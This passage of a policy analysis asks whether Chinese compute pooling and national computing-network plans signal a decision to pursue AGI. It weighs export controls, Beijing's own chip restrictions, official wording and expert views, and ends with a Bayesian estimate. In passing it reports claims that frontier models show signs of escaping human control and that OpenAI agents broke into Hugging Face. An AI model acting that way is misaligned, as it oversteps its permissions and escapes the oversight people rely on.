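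A leadership in a hurry to build AGI would be unlikely to wait that long. But a live register of which data centres have which chips would help a government that later wanted to requisition the chips. The network could therefore make a decision to build AGI easier to carry out without being evidence that anyone has made that decision.

### Plans older than the chip controls

The network's official history starts in December 2020, when the NDRC and three other central departments issued guidelines for an integrated system of big data centres as part of a drive to build new infrastructure and revive the economy (Ouyang, 2020, *Norms to spur big data collaborations*). On 26 May 2021, more than 16 months before the chip controls of October 2022, an NDRC official announced the start of work on the computing hubs (Xinhua, 2021, *China accelerates construction of integrated big data center*).

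The 2021 hub plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, launched "East Data, West Compute", a programme to process data from the crowded east in western regions with more land and renewable energy. It already called for pools of computing resources across industries, regions and levels of government. The goals were to save energy, match supply with demand and prevent local governments from all building at once. The western hubs were meant to handle back-office processing, offline analysis and storage. AI appears only as inference, listed alongside disaster warnings, remote medicine and video calls.

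Caixin's *China to Build Data Center Clusters Nationwide to Plug Shortage* (2021) shows that the word "shortage" was in use before the chip controls. The industry then lacked large, dense data centres. In February 2022 the NDRC and three other departments approved eight hubs and ten clusters. NDRC official Sun Wei explained on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, that the eastern regions were short of land and energy. He compared the project to the canals that carry water from southern China to the north.

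The October 2022 controls therefore cannot have caused the network, though earlier American restrictions may have influenced it. Huawei and Sugon had been on the Entity List since 2019, and the 2021 plan also promotes domestic server chips, operating systems and databases. But Chinese planners had wanted domestic technology long before the listings, so it is unclear from the plan's wording how much the listings mattered.

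### Which later changes answer the controls

In DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer argues that the effect of the controls is visible in three policies in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026. The plan would pool compute nationally and send work to underused data centres. It would stop local officials from wasting money on ill-considered projects. It would also move organisations from their own small server rooms to large public clouds, which would use scarce chips more efficiently. China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

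Two of these policies have clear precedents in the 2021 hub plan, which called for resource pools and warned against local governments "rushing in all at once" (*yi hong er shang*). NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi used the same phrase about computing networks in July 2026, as quoted in 证券时报's *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026). Chinese planners worry about duplicate investment in many industries. The controls have made each wasted chip more expensive, but the policy of preventing waste predates them.

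Other changes came after 2022. In December 2023, five authorities issued a plan for the national hubs to receive more than 60% of new computing power by the end of 2025. Key technologies were to be "basically safe and reliable" by then, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). In Chinese policy, that phrase usually implies domestic suppliers, or at least suppliers that a foreign government can't cut off.

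An official action plan for interconnecting compute (*算力互联互通行动计划*), public by mid-2025, contains the most specific response to a chip shortage. It calls for software that can train one model on clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips of different kinds.

Mixed clusters are hard to run well because fast chips may have to wait for slow ones. Suppose an operator combines 10,000 fast chips with 10,000 that are half as fast. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones spend half their time waiting, and the cluster does no more than the fast chips could do alone. If the software gives the fast chips twice as much work, the cluster performs like 15,000 fast chips. An operator that could buy another 10,000 fast chips would have little reason to mix in slower ones. Chinese operators often can't, and they own a mixture of older Nvidia chips and several domestic brands.

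*China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a paper from MERICS, a German research institute on China, connects the network and the controls more closely. It attributes the organisation of scarce compute for AI training "partly" to US export controls, but dates the underlying infrastructure project to 2021. Its best example is China Computing Net, a grid of different kinds of chips that Peng Cheng Laboratory runs with Huawei. Huawei used the laboratory's machines in developing its PanGu language models.

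Generative AI complicates any comparison of plans from before and after October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the US controls, and Chinese demand for training compute would have risen without them. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes in DigiChina that officials drafted the previous five-year plan before both events. The shift towards AI-specific computing in the industry ministry's 2023–2025 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* could be a response to the controls or to ChatGPT. Software for mixed clusters is easier to attribute to the controls, because a boom in demand alone would not make operators combine incompatible chips.

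The controls have therefore probably changed the network's purpose and the chips it uses, but they did not create it. Schaefer expects a better-coordinated system to serve China well whatever happens to the controls.

### Beijing's part in the shortage

Chinese government policy has also contributed to the shortage. In July 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20. In September the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

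A larger case is the 600,000 H200s that were still in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting Beijing's approval. At about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, they would provide about 590 EFLOPS (an EFLOPS is a quintillion operations per second). China's total AI computing capacity in June was 2,185 EFLOPS, also at 16-bit precision, according to 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). Beijing was therefore keeping out chips equal to about 27% of that total. The comparison is rough because the official figure adds up the theoretical capacity of very different machines.

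Beijing also limits demand for foreign chips. In 2025 it issued guidance that new data centres with any state funding should use only domestic AI chips, according to Reuters (2026). A developer that rents from such a centre uses Chinese chips partly because of Beijing's guidance.

Elsewhere the government relies on price incentives. The city of Beijing's vouchers repay 40% of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30% of the cost of foreign compute. A developer that buys 1 million yuan of compute pays 600,000 yuan after the voucher if the hardware is Chinese and 700,000 if it is foreign. Chinese compute can therefore be almost 17% more expensive before the voucher and still cost the developer no more than foreign compute. The city subsidizes foreign compute too, so it did not mean to drive foreign chips out altogether.

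Writing in DigiChina, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management adds two larger incentives. China's finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when officials compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres with Chinese AI processors. He argues that Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because public customers effectively required it. Zhipu's Entity List designation also encouraged the change.

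It makes little difference to a company that needs chips which government withholds them. The survival explanation can therefore still be right about the company's motive. It is weaker as an account of the cause, because some of the shortage and some of the pooling would remain even if the US lifted all its restrictions.

The effects of US controls and Beijing's own import restrictions are hard to separate completely, because Beijing's distrust of American chips partly reflects American policy. After Washington reversed its policy on the H20, Chinese officials might reasonably want the country's data centres to manage without Nvidia. Some of the shortage caused by Beijing's restrictions is therefore an indirect effect of the US controls, though Beijing could end that shortage by approving the imports.

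A government that deliberately accepts a chip shortage must value something more than having the chips now. The obvious candidate is self-reliance, which a government can pursue without believing in AGI. If Alibaba and ByteDance could buy as many H200s as they wanted, they would order fewer Ascends, and Huawei would have less money and experience for improving them.

A decision to pursue AGI would not predict the refusal nearly as well. Leaders who wanted AGI soon would give up a great deal by leaving 600,000 good chips in Hong Kong, so the refusal makes a hurried AGI programme somewhat less likely. It doesn't rule out an AGI programme, because leaders might refuse the chips if they expected a long race and feared that Washington would cut off supplies halfway through.

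### Pooling where chips are on open sale

If shared compute and absorbed start-ups also appear in countries that can import Nvidia's best chips, both can arise without an AGI decision or a shortage caused by export controls.

Europe pools public compute on a large scale. The European Union and participating states set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 to buy supercomputers that none of them would readily have bought alone. Its largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia superchips, and is used for AI training, climate research and other science. It cost roughly €500 million, half from EuroHPC and half from German public funds. In February 2025 the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. The Commission wanted European companies and researchers to train very large models without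 depending on foreign providers, an aim much like Beijing's goal of self-reliance.

The United States has a more modest scheme. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft. The partners contribute computing time, data and models, which academic researchers can apply to use. The purpose is to let universities do AI research they could not otherwise afford.

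American companies have consolidated too. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had raised $1.3 billion the year before and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with its partners. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. As with 01.AI and Alibaba, the start-up survived. Inflection could buy the best chips in the world, but it lacked a business that could pay for continued frontier training.

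These examples show that such events happen without Chinese conditions, but not how often. Calculating a base rate would require counting all comparable start-ups and public computing schemes in each country, including those that never shared or merged anything.

The Chinese network is also broader in scope than its Western counterparts. American Affairs notes that the United States has no national system for routing computing work and no national voucher programme for AI start-ups. It attributes the lack of a routing system to private financing, local permits and overlapping authorities. EuroHPC allocates time on machines that it helped to buy, whereas Chinese officials want a single system that also covers private providers. A shared public cluster in China is therefore unsurprising given foreign experience, but a nationwide routing system has no close parallel abroad.

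### The 2 trillion yuan plan

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) gives the main terms. The NDRC would lead the work, and the state telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites, which would form one connected network by 2028. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. Most of the money would come from government debt, supplemented by bank loans and private capital.

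The state was apparently putting up the money, choosing the operators and joining scattered sites into one system, which could look like an AGI decision to someone watching for one. But the report's sources described the plan as early and subject to change, and neither the NDRC nor the two operators immediately responded to Reuters.

Schaefer's firm, Trivium China, answered the next day that the number was 18 months old. According to its *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), officials projected about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years when they launched data infrastructure guidelines in January 2025. Trivium also considered the sum small. It comes to about $60 billion a year, compared with $760 billion of expected capital spending by the largest American cloud companies in 2026.

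Fan (2025), in *National data infra design underway*, confirms the sum but shows that it covered more than computing power. Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, told reporters in January 2025 that data infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan a year in direct investment, and he included networks and data security in that figure. The guidelines themselves, translated as NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), are mostly about helping organisations find, exchange and use one another's data, with compute in a supporting role.

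Trivium was therefore right that 2 trillion yuan was not a new number, but the January forecast and the June draft could be different plans with the same total. Looking for an earlier version of each reported term is a better test than comparing totals.

| Term reported in June 2026 | Earlier public version |
|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan over five years | January 2025 forecast, for data infrastructure in general |
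| One connected network by 2028 | Action plan public by mid-2025, which aimed to link the country's public compute by 2028 |
| At least 80% domestic technology | 2025 guidance that state-funded data centres use only domestic AI chips |
| Part of the six networks | Leadership decision of April 2026 |
| Two state telecom companies run most sites | No such role in Shen's January 2025 forecast |
| Mostly government debt | No such commitment in Shen's January 2025 forecast |

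If the 2025 guidance already required every AI chip in a state-funded centre to be Chinese, a minimum domestic share of 80% for core technology might even be a relaxation, unless both rules applied. The link to the six networks was also public. On 8 June, the day before Bloomberg's story, *China treibt Ausbau der „sechs Netze“ zur Stärkung der Modernisierung voran* (王, 2026) described the leadership's decisions on the networks for German readers of a Chinese state website.

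The financing is the most important part that appears to be new, because a government that borrows for data centres gives up other uses of the money, but it is also the least settled. Seven weeks later, Jiang Yi said computing power relied mainly on investment by enterprises. Both accounts could be true, because China Mobile and China Telecom are enterprises and could invest money the state had borrowed. An analyst can't know how much the state itself has committed until the government publishes a budget or a bond programme.

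The same caution applies to the 4 trillion yuan that Jiang announced in July. It comes from a different estimate than the June figure and may count investment by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which the June figure excluded, so it may not represent a doubling in less than two months. Large totals were also common before the chip controls. In April 2022 an NDRC official forecast more than 3 trillion yuan of investment in big data centres and related fields between 2021 and 2025 (Ouyang, 2022, *China plans major hike in big data investment*).

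The January 2025 forecast, the June 2026 report and the July 2026 announcement are better treated as overlapping descriptions of one long programme until some specific change, such as a new source of money, shows otherwise. Counting them as three decisions would suggest a rapid escalation. News reports show when journalists learned of a plan, but Chinese officials may have been discussing it, or even publishing parts of it, for years.

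In late November 2026, three ministries announced that they would build a unified national platform to monitor and dispatch compute, according to 第一财经's *三部门：优化算力资源供给 构建“枢纽—区域—边缘”多层级算力设施架构* (2026). Better dispatch of compute between regions was already an aim of the 2021 hub plan, under which western data centres were expected to spend much of their time on backups. The platform could eventually be used for central control of the country's chips, but it would be a mistake to read the announcement as preparation for that.

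## Evidence for and against a Chinese decision to pursue AGI

Evidence that Chinese firms or ministries are pooling compute can only raise or lower an analyst's existing estimate of Beijing's intentions. That estimate has to come from other evidence, such as official documents, speeches and spending, or the analyst will count the pooling twice.

Most Western specialists think Beijing has not made AGI a priority over its other goals. However, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI* and found that certainty on this point was weakening.

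### The case for a decision

The fullest argument that Beijing is pursuing AGI is Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025. Johnson traces AGI from a research topic in the State Council's 2017 AI plan to what he considers an explicit goal of national policy by 2025.

In his account, local governments tried the idea first. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Its director, the computer-vision researcher Song-Chun Zhu, wants to build agents with people's core cognitive abilities. In May 2023 the city published measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI". Inner Mongolia and Anhui held general-AI competitions that December. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme with five subfields, including embodied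 and brain-inspired intelligence.

National leaders followed, according to Johnson. In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI, and in August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Other analysts treat AI Plus as proof that Beijing cares more about applications than AGI. Johnson argues that the party wants both, because widespread use of AI brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China general intelligence under its own control.

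A 2022 CSET study by Hannas and colleagues found many state-backed general AI projects, and CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how one city exposes AI to real-world problems as part of China's "march to general AI". Wuhan expected its computing centres to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, which is about 1.4% of the national total for June 2026 if both figures use the same precision. Wuhan is good evidence of a local ambition that the state tolerates and helps to fund, but a national priority would need far more computing power.

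The best official evidence that China has decided to pursue AGI is its 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which commits to exploring *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). How much that commitment means depends partly on how one translates the term.

### A term with two meanings

*Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". Together they can mean either AGI or AI that handles many kinds of task, unlike a specialised system such as face recognition. A chatbot that writes, translates and programs is already general-purpose AI. A government might promote such AI to improve software in hospitals and factories, without expecting AGI.

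Chinese writers use *tongyong rengong zhineng* both for human-level AI and for existing large models. In June 2024 the trade paper *China Electronics News* (2024) said the industry had already entered the stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, represented by large models. The state think tank CCID (2025) measured the "*tongyong rengong zhineng* industry" by the market for large language models. Neither use makes much sense if the term means human-level AI.

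In 2026 the stronger meaning appeared in prominent party outlets. In January a discussion in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, paired the term with superintelligence. In July Zhong Yan, writing on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, used the term to report Elon Musk's warning that AI might escape human control once someone achieves AGI.

In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI. This is the most important early use of the term and the hardest to interpret. A People's Daily article later explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. In ChinaTalk's early 2025 debate between an imaginary Believer and Skeptic, the Skeptic cites this article as evidence that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. Kyle Chan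 (2026) agrees in *Does China care about AGI?*. But the passage Chan quotes also describes general AI as "strong AI" with a human-like ability to apply what it has learned to new problems. Many researchers use "strong AI" for human-level intelligence, so the AGI reading of the article is more plausible than Chan and the Skeptic allow.

The ambiguity between AGI and general-purpose AI weakens much of Johnson's evidence. For example, Beijing's 2023 measures support computing, data and large models, and apply the results to government services, medicine, finance and driving. A city would do the same if it wanted only general-purpose AI. The English translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article from the Chinese military's newspaper, makes this objection in an introduction and concludes that much of what Johnson cites fits the general-purpose reading better.

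Some of Johnson's main national examples don't use the term AGI. He acknowledges that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 largely avoided it, and Chan notes that Xi did not mention AGI in April 2025 and that AI Plus does not refer to it directly. The industry ministry's June 2025 meeting, another of Johnson's examples, concerned *tongyong da moxing*, or "general large models", which Chinese companies already sell. In these cases Johnson infers an interest in AGI from calls for frontier breakthroughs, which any government competing in technology might make.

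This criticism applies less to BIGAI, because Zhu's research aims at human-like intelligence however one translates the institute's name. BIGAI shows that the Chinese state funds some AGI research, but not that it puts AGI ahead of other goals.

### The sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The relevant sentence encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. It ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Qian's guest essay for ChinaTalk, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, translates this phrase as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, translates it as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In Qian's translation, AGI is a goal China has yet to reach, while the forum post's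 wording could also describe ways to develop a technology that China already has.

Qian considers the 2026 wording clearer than the 2017 wording because the sentence after it promotes general-purpose large models alongside industry-specific ones. If *tongyong rengong zhineng* meant today's general-purpose AI, the planners would have had little reason to call for exploring paths to it and then discuss general-purpose models separately. She also notes that the listed technologies closely match the routes to AGI that Chinese scientists had already proposed.

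Her reading is probably right, but the contrast doesn't settle the matter, because planners might use one term for a field of research and another for a type of product within it. The phrase also closely resembles the one in Beijing's 2023 measures, *tansuo tongyong rengong zhineng xin lujing*, which Chan considers hardly different from ordinary AI policy. Johnson would see this resemblance as support for his claim that local experiments shape national strategy.

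Even if the phrase does refer to AGI, the plan is weak evidence that Beijing has decided to put AGI ahead of other goals. The phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages, and the executive summary does not mention AGI. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" ("AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is coming soon and will transform the world). She thinks Beijing is exploring AGI now and might race towards it later.

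An AGI race might also look different in China. Qian finds that many leading Chinese scientists expect human-level intelligence to require a body. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, for example, describes three stages, in which language models interact with people, then agents with virtual worlds, and finally robots with the physical world. American laboratories put more hope in AI that writes code and improves itself. Qian suspects that the chip shortage partly explains the difference, since a country with many factories and too few chips has reason to favour a theory in which factories and robots matter more than compute. If she is right, American controls have influenced what Chinese scientists mean by AGI, and the first signs of a Chinese AGI programme might be in robotics rather than in giant clusters.

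### The case against

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI. According to Chan, they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, health care, research, education and public services.

In his testimony, Chan also describes China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like" and notes that the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls, particularly in semiconductors. Chinese planners thus used strong language for a technology they considered urgent, but in the same document they chose the word "explore" for AGI.

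Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that three contests matter more to most Chinese developers than AGI does: getting more from each chip, spreading their models widely by giving them away, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. Chan's testimony makes the same argument under the same three headings, so the two should not count as independent opinions.

Brookings and Chan both attribute the Chinese focus on efficiency partly to American controls. A developer that wanted AGI above all else but couldn't get enough chips would also work hard on efficiency, so this focus is weaker evidence about Chinese aims than it would be if chips were plentiful. The work on robots and free models is somewhat better evidence, since a developer short of chips could have saved its compute for frontier research.

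ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites government funding as evidence against a Chinese decision to pursue AGI. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round after the 2023 Politburo meeting, but it grouped AGI with the metaverse and humanoid robots and wanted data centres with only 1,024 GPUs. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. The bank planned to spread this $28 billion a year over chips, data, robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-altitude aircraft.

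Regulators have also been willing to slow AI down. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public. The delay suggests that the government put control ahead of speed, although a government that believed it was in a race to AGI might still regulate chatbots because their answers are politically sensitive.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but warned that the debate reflected only the situation at the time. The Skeptic's claim that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips has become dated, since by late 2026 several companies had announced or reportedly planned them. These were companies' projects, however, and the points about the government have held up better.

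Chan gives reasons why Beijing might see AGI differently from Washington. Chinese leaders and researchers are less sure that today's methods will lead to AGI soon. They also tend to assume that if the United States reached AGI first, China could catch up, as it did with electric cars, so they feel less need to hurry.

This evidence concerns only what China does in public. Chan argues that a secret race is unlikely because officials discuss *tongyong rengong zhineng* openly and let company founders do the same. But open discussion might continue alongside a secret programme, and suddenly ending it would attract attention. The armed forces are especially hard to observe. In January 2025 Rong and Hu, of China's National Defense University, described AGI in the military's newspaper as matching human intelligence. They warned that an adversary could use it in a surprise attack and asked whether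 anyone could control it. Hu has some standing in the military, having held the rank of major general and designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. But the translator found no visible follow-up to the article, and Chinese military writing has since concentrated on more practical uses of AI.

### Fear of AGI and the decision to build it

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an essay by Qing Yuan, *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November.

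*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay may be less important than this suggests. Some Chinese readers take its term for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, as a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the essay may express the journal's view without marking a change of policy. It also came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, so the party may have wanted to show that it took the subject seriously.

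The warning is one sentence in a long essay about international rules. Qing discusses it alongside faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. He wants better tools for detecting risks, firm safety limits, help for developing countries and human control of AI at all times. He also criticises unnamed countries for export controls. He does not call for China to build AGI or for anyone to slow down, and he never uses the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

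Other Chinese officials and writers hold similar views. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for that risk. In his July commentary, Zhong Yan discussed how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and concluded that the danger was no reason to refuse to develop or use AI.

ChinaTalk's Believer reasonably argues that nobody would worry about extinction from AGI without believing that AGI was possible. A decision to pursue AGI requires that belief, but leaders who hold it might race, regulate, negotiate with rivals, or let companies continue while they watch for trouble.

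A rough calculation shows how little the essay should change an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that China's leaders expect AGI soon, and a 20% chance that leaders who expect it would put it ahead of other goals. The probability of a decision to pursue AGI is then 8%. If the essay raises the chance that they expect AGI soon to 50%, the probability of a decision rises to 10%. But leaders who fear losing control of AGI may also be less eager to build it quickly. If the 20% chance falls to 15%, the probability of a decision is 7.5%, slightly below the original 8%.

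These inputs are guesses, but about 10% seems a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that Beijing has decided to pursue AGI, before counting any pooling. Most specialists doubt that it has, the strongest official text supporting the claim is half a sentence, and China has no known AGI programme comparable to its chip programme. Someone who found Johnson more persuasive, or who worried more about secrecy, could defend 20%.

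### Founders and the state

The clearest Chinese statements about AGI come from companies. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI". A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows the same commitment, according to Thompson. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on for the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, regards AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the step after it.

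These people have their own reasons for pursuing AGI. Wu has pointed out that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a company that could automate most human work would create the world's largest industry. Zhang Peng described Zhipu's path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year. Liu keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same systems if he stopped and because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share theirs, not because of an order from Beijing.

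Johnson would object that the separation is artificial in China, where the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies such as Alibaba are expected to deliver the breakthroughs. But the government can influence these companies without sharing all their aims. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Liang met Premier Li Qiang, reportedly to discuss the government's annual work report. The report went on to promote AI-enabled phones and computers, as well as AI Plus, which had already been in the previous year's report. If Liang had hoped to persuade Li to pursue AGI, he seems to have failed.

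Scientists' ideas do sometimes reach China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, a professor who believes that AGI must be able to deal with physical surroundings and other people as well as data, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Qian also finds that state-backed laboratories justify AGI research by presenting it as a contribution to AI Plus. This makes official support for their work ambiguous, because an official may have approved a project for its industrial uses while the scientists who proposed it were aiming for AGI.

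The experts Thompson interviewed disagree less than they seem to, because some of their claims are about companies and others are about the government. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe. Sheehan says that China's political leadership cares more about AI than about any other technology but has not made AGI the centre of its thinking.

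### What each side would accept as evidence

In his essay, Chan lists three changes that would make him take an AGI race more seriously: the Chinese government letting in as many Nvidia H200 chips as possible, taking over companies' data centres to centralise compute, and ceasing to promote open models so that foreigners could not copy China's best work.

By late 2026 Beijing had not made the first change, since it was still keeping H200s out of the mainland. The second change is a form of pooling, so it can't inform an estimate meant to exclude pooling. The evidence on open models is less settled. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, Xi again praised open source and laboratory leaders reported no pressure to close their models, but Asia Society notes public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Such restrictions would count under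 Chan's third indicator, though a government might also impose them to keep a model with dangerous hacking abilities from foreign users.

ChinaTalk would look for radical centralisation of resources by the government or major investors, along with a change in their public statements. It makes sense to require both, because officials can adopt fashionable language about AGI without funding it, or reallocate chips for unrelated reasons.

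Johnson, in the Jamestown Foundation analysis, requires less evidence. He already accepts the policy record as proof of a strategic commitment to AGI, and he expects stricter official targets for compute, model capability and the use of agents, followed by new national programmes built around large models. Chan could accept all of these and still see a government spreading a useful technology. It is harder to say what would change Johnson's mind. He thinks that applications and frontier research support each other, so another plan for AI in factories would not count against his view. A fairer test would be whether Beijing had repeatedly cut frontier research to pay for applications.

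Qian gives less weight to official vocabulary than any of them. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, but did not describe this as a step towards self-improving AI. She therefore wants analysts to track what Chinese laboratories can do. Tracking capabilities would give earlier warning of AGI, but it would not show whether the leadership had chosen to pursue it, since a company could build AGI without being told to.

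## How far the shortage weakens pooling as evidence

Pooling is weaker evidence of an AGI decision if Chinese firms would be likely to pool without one. During a chip shortage they quite likely would, so most pooling should raise the rough 10% estimate of such a decision only a little.

### Evidence that fits every explanation

Evidence is diagnostic if it helps an analyst choose between explanations. Richards Heuer illustrates this with the example of a fever in the chapter "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). A high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause it.

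Heuer recommends that analysts list all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then check how well each item fits each hypothesis. They delete items that fit all the hypotheses equally well, since those items don't help choose between them. They then try to disprove hypotheses instead of confirming them, because anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a favourite explanation.

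JD Cloud's planned cluster, Tencent's lease from Oracle and the national computing network are all consistent with a Chinese decision to pursue AGI. But a chip shortage could also explain the cluster and the lease, and the government's preference for public works could also explain the network.

Few items of evidence fit two hypotheses to exactly the same degree, so Heuer suggests that analysts may replace the pluses and minuses in the table with probabilities. For each hypothesis, they estimate how likely they would be to see the item if that hypothesis were true.

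### The calculation

Bayes' rule turns those probabilities into a revised estimate. In its odds form, the rule is:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio here is the chance of pooling if there has been an AGI decision, divided by the chance of pooling if there has not. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA tests of Bayes' rule and gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

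Suppose the prior chance that China has made an AGI decision is 10%, and that it would pool compute with 90% probability if it had and 20% probability if it had not. Out of 1,000 hypothetical cases, China has made the decision in 100 and pools in 90 of those. It also pools in 180 of the other 900. China has therefore made the decision in 90 of the 270 cases with pooling, so an analyst's estimate rises from 10% to 33% on seeing it pool.

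If US restrictions raise the chance of pooling without a decision from 20% to 70%, the same 90 Chinas pool because of a decision, but 630 others pool without one. The estimate rises only to 90 in 720, or 12.5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.3.

These inputs are invented. The 10% has some basis in official texts, but nobody can measure the other numbers because there is only one China to observe. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, warns that even expert analysts' figures are only approximate. In a very similar example of his, an analyst starts with a 10% chance that Israel is planning an offensive against Syria. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark is 99% likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80% likely if it isn't, so the estimate rises to 12%.

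The inputs are very uncertain, so the rows below change one at a time to show which matters most. The starting values are a 10% prior, a 90% chance of pooling with a decision and a 70% chance without one.

| Input changed | Range tried | Estimate after seeing pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pooling without an AGI decision | 20% to 90% | 33% falling to 10% |
| Prior chance of an AGI decision | 5% to 20% | 6% rising to 24% |
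| Chance of pooling with an AGI decision | 60% to 100% | 9% rising to 14% |

The estimate depends most on the chance of pooling without a decision, which a shortage changes directly. Even if an AGI programme were certain to pool compute, the estimate would stay just below 14%. Someone who considers pooling a serious warning would therefore do better to argue that Chinese firms have few other reasons to pool, because better proof that AGI needs giant clusters would barely raise the estimate.

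The restrictions may also weaken the evidence less than this example suggests. Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories are short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls, and Beijing promotes shared computing for reasons of its own. If the chance of pooling had been 50% without any US restrictions, seeing it would have raised the estimate only to about 17%. The restrictions would then have lowered that figure to 12.5%, a much smaller change than from 33%. In that case, pooling would not be a strong indicator even if the restrictions were lifted.

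The 70% is an average over different situations. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the shortage is severe and a 20% chance that it is mild. Without a decision, firms would pool with 80% probability in a severe shortage and 30% probability in a mild one, which gives a weighted average of 70%. If the analyst then learned that chips were fairly easy to get, the right figure would be 30%, and the same pooling would raise the estimate to 25%.

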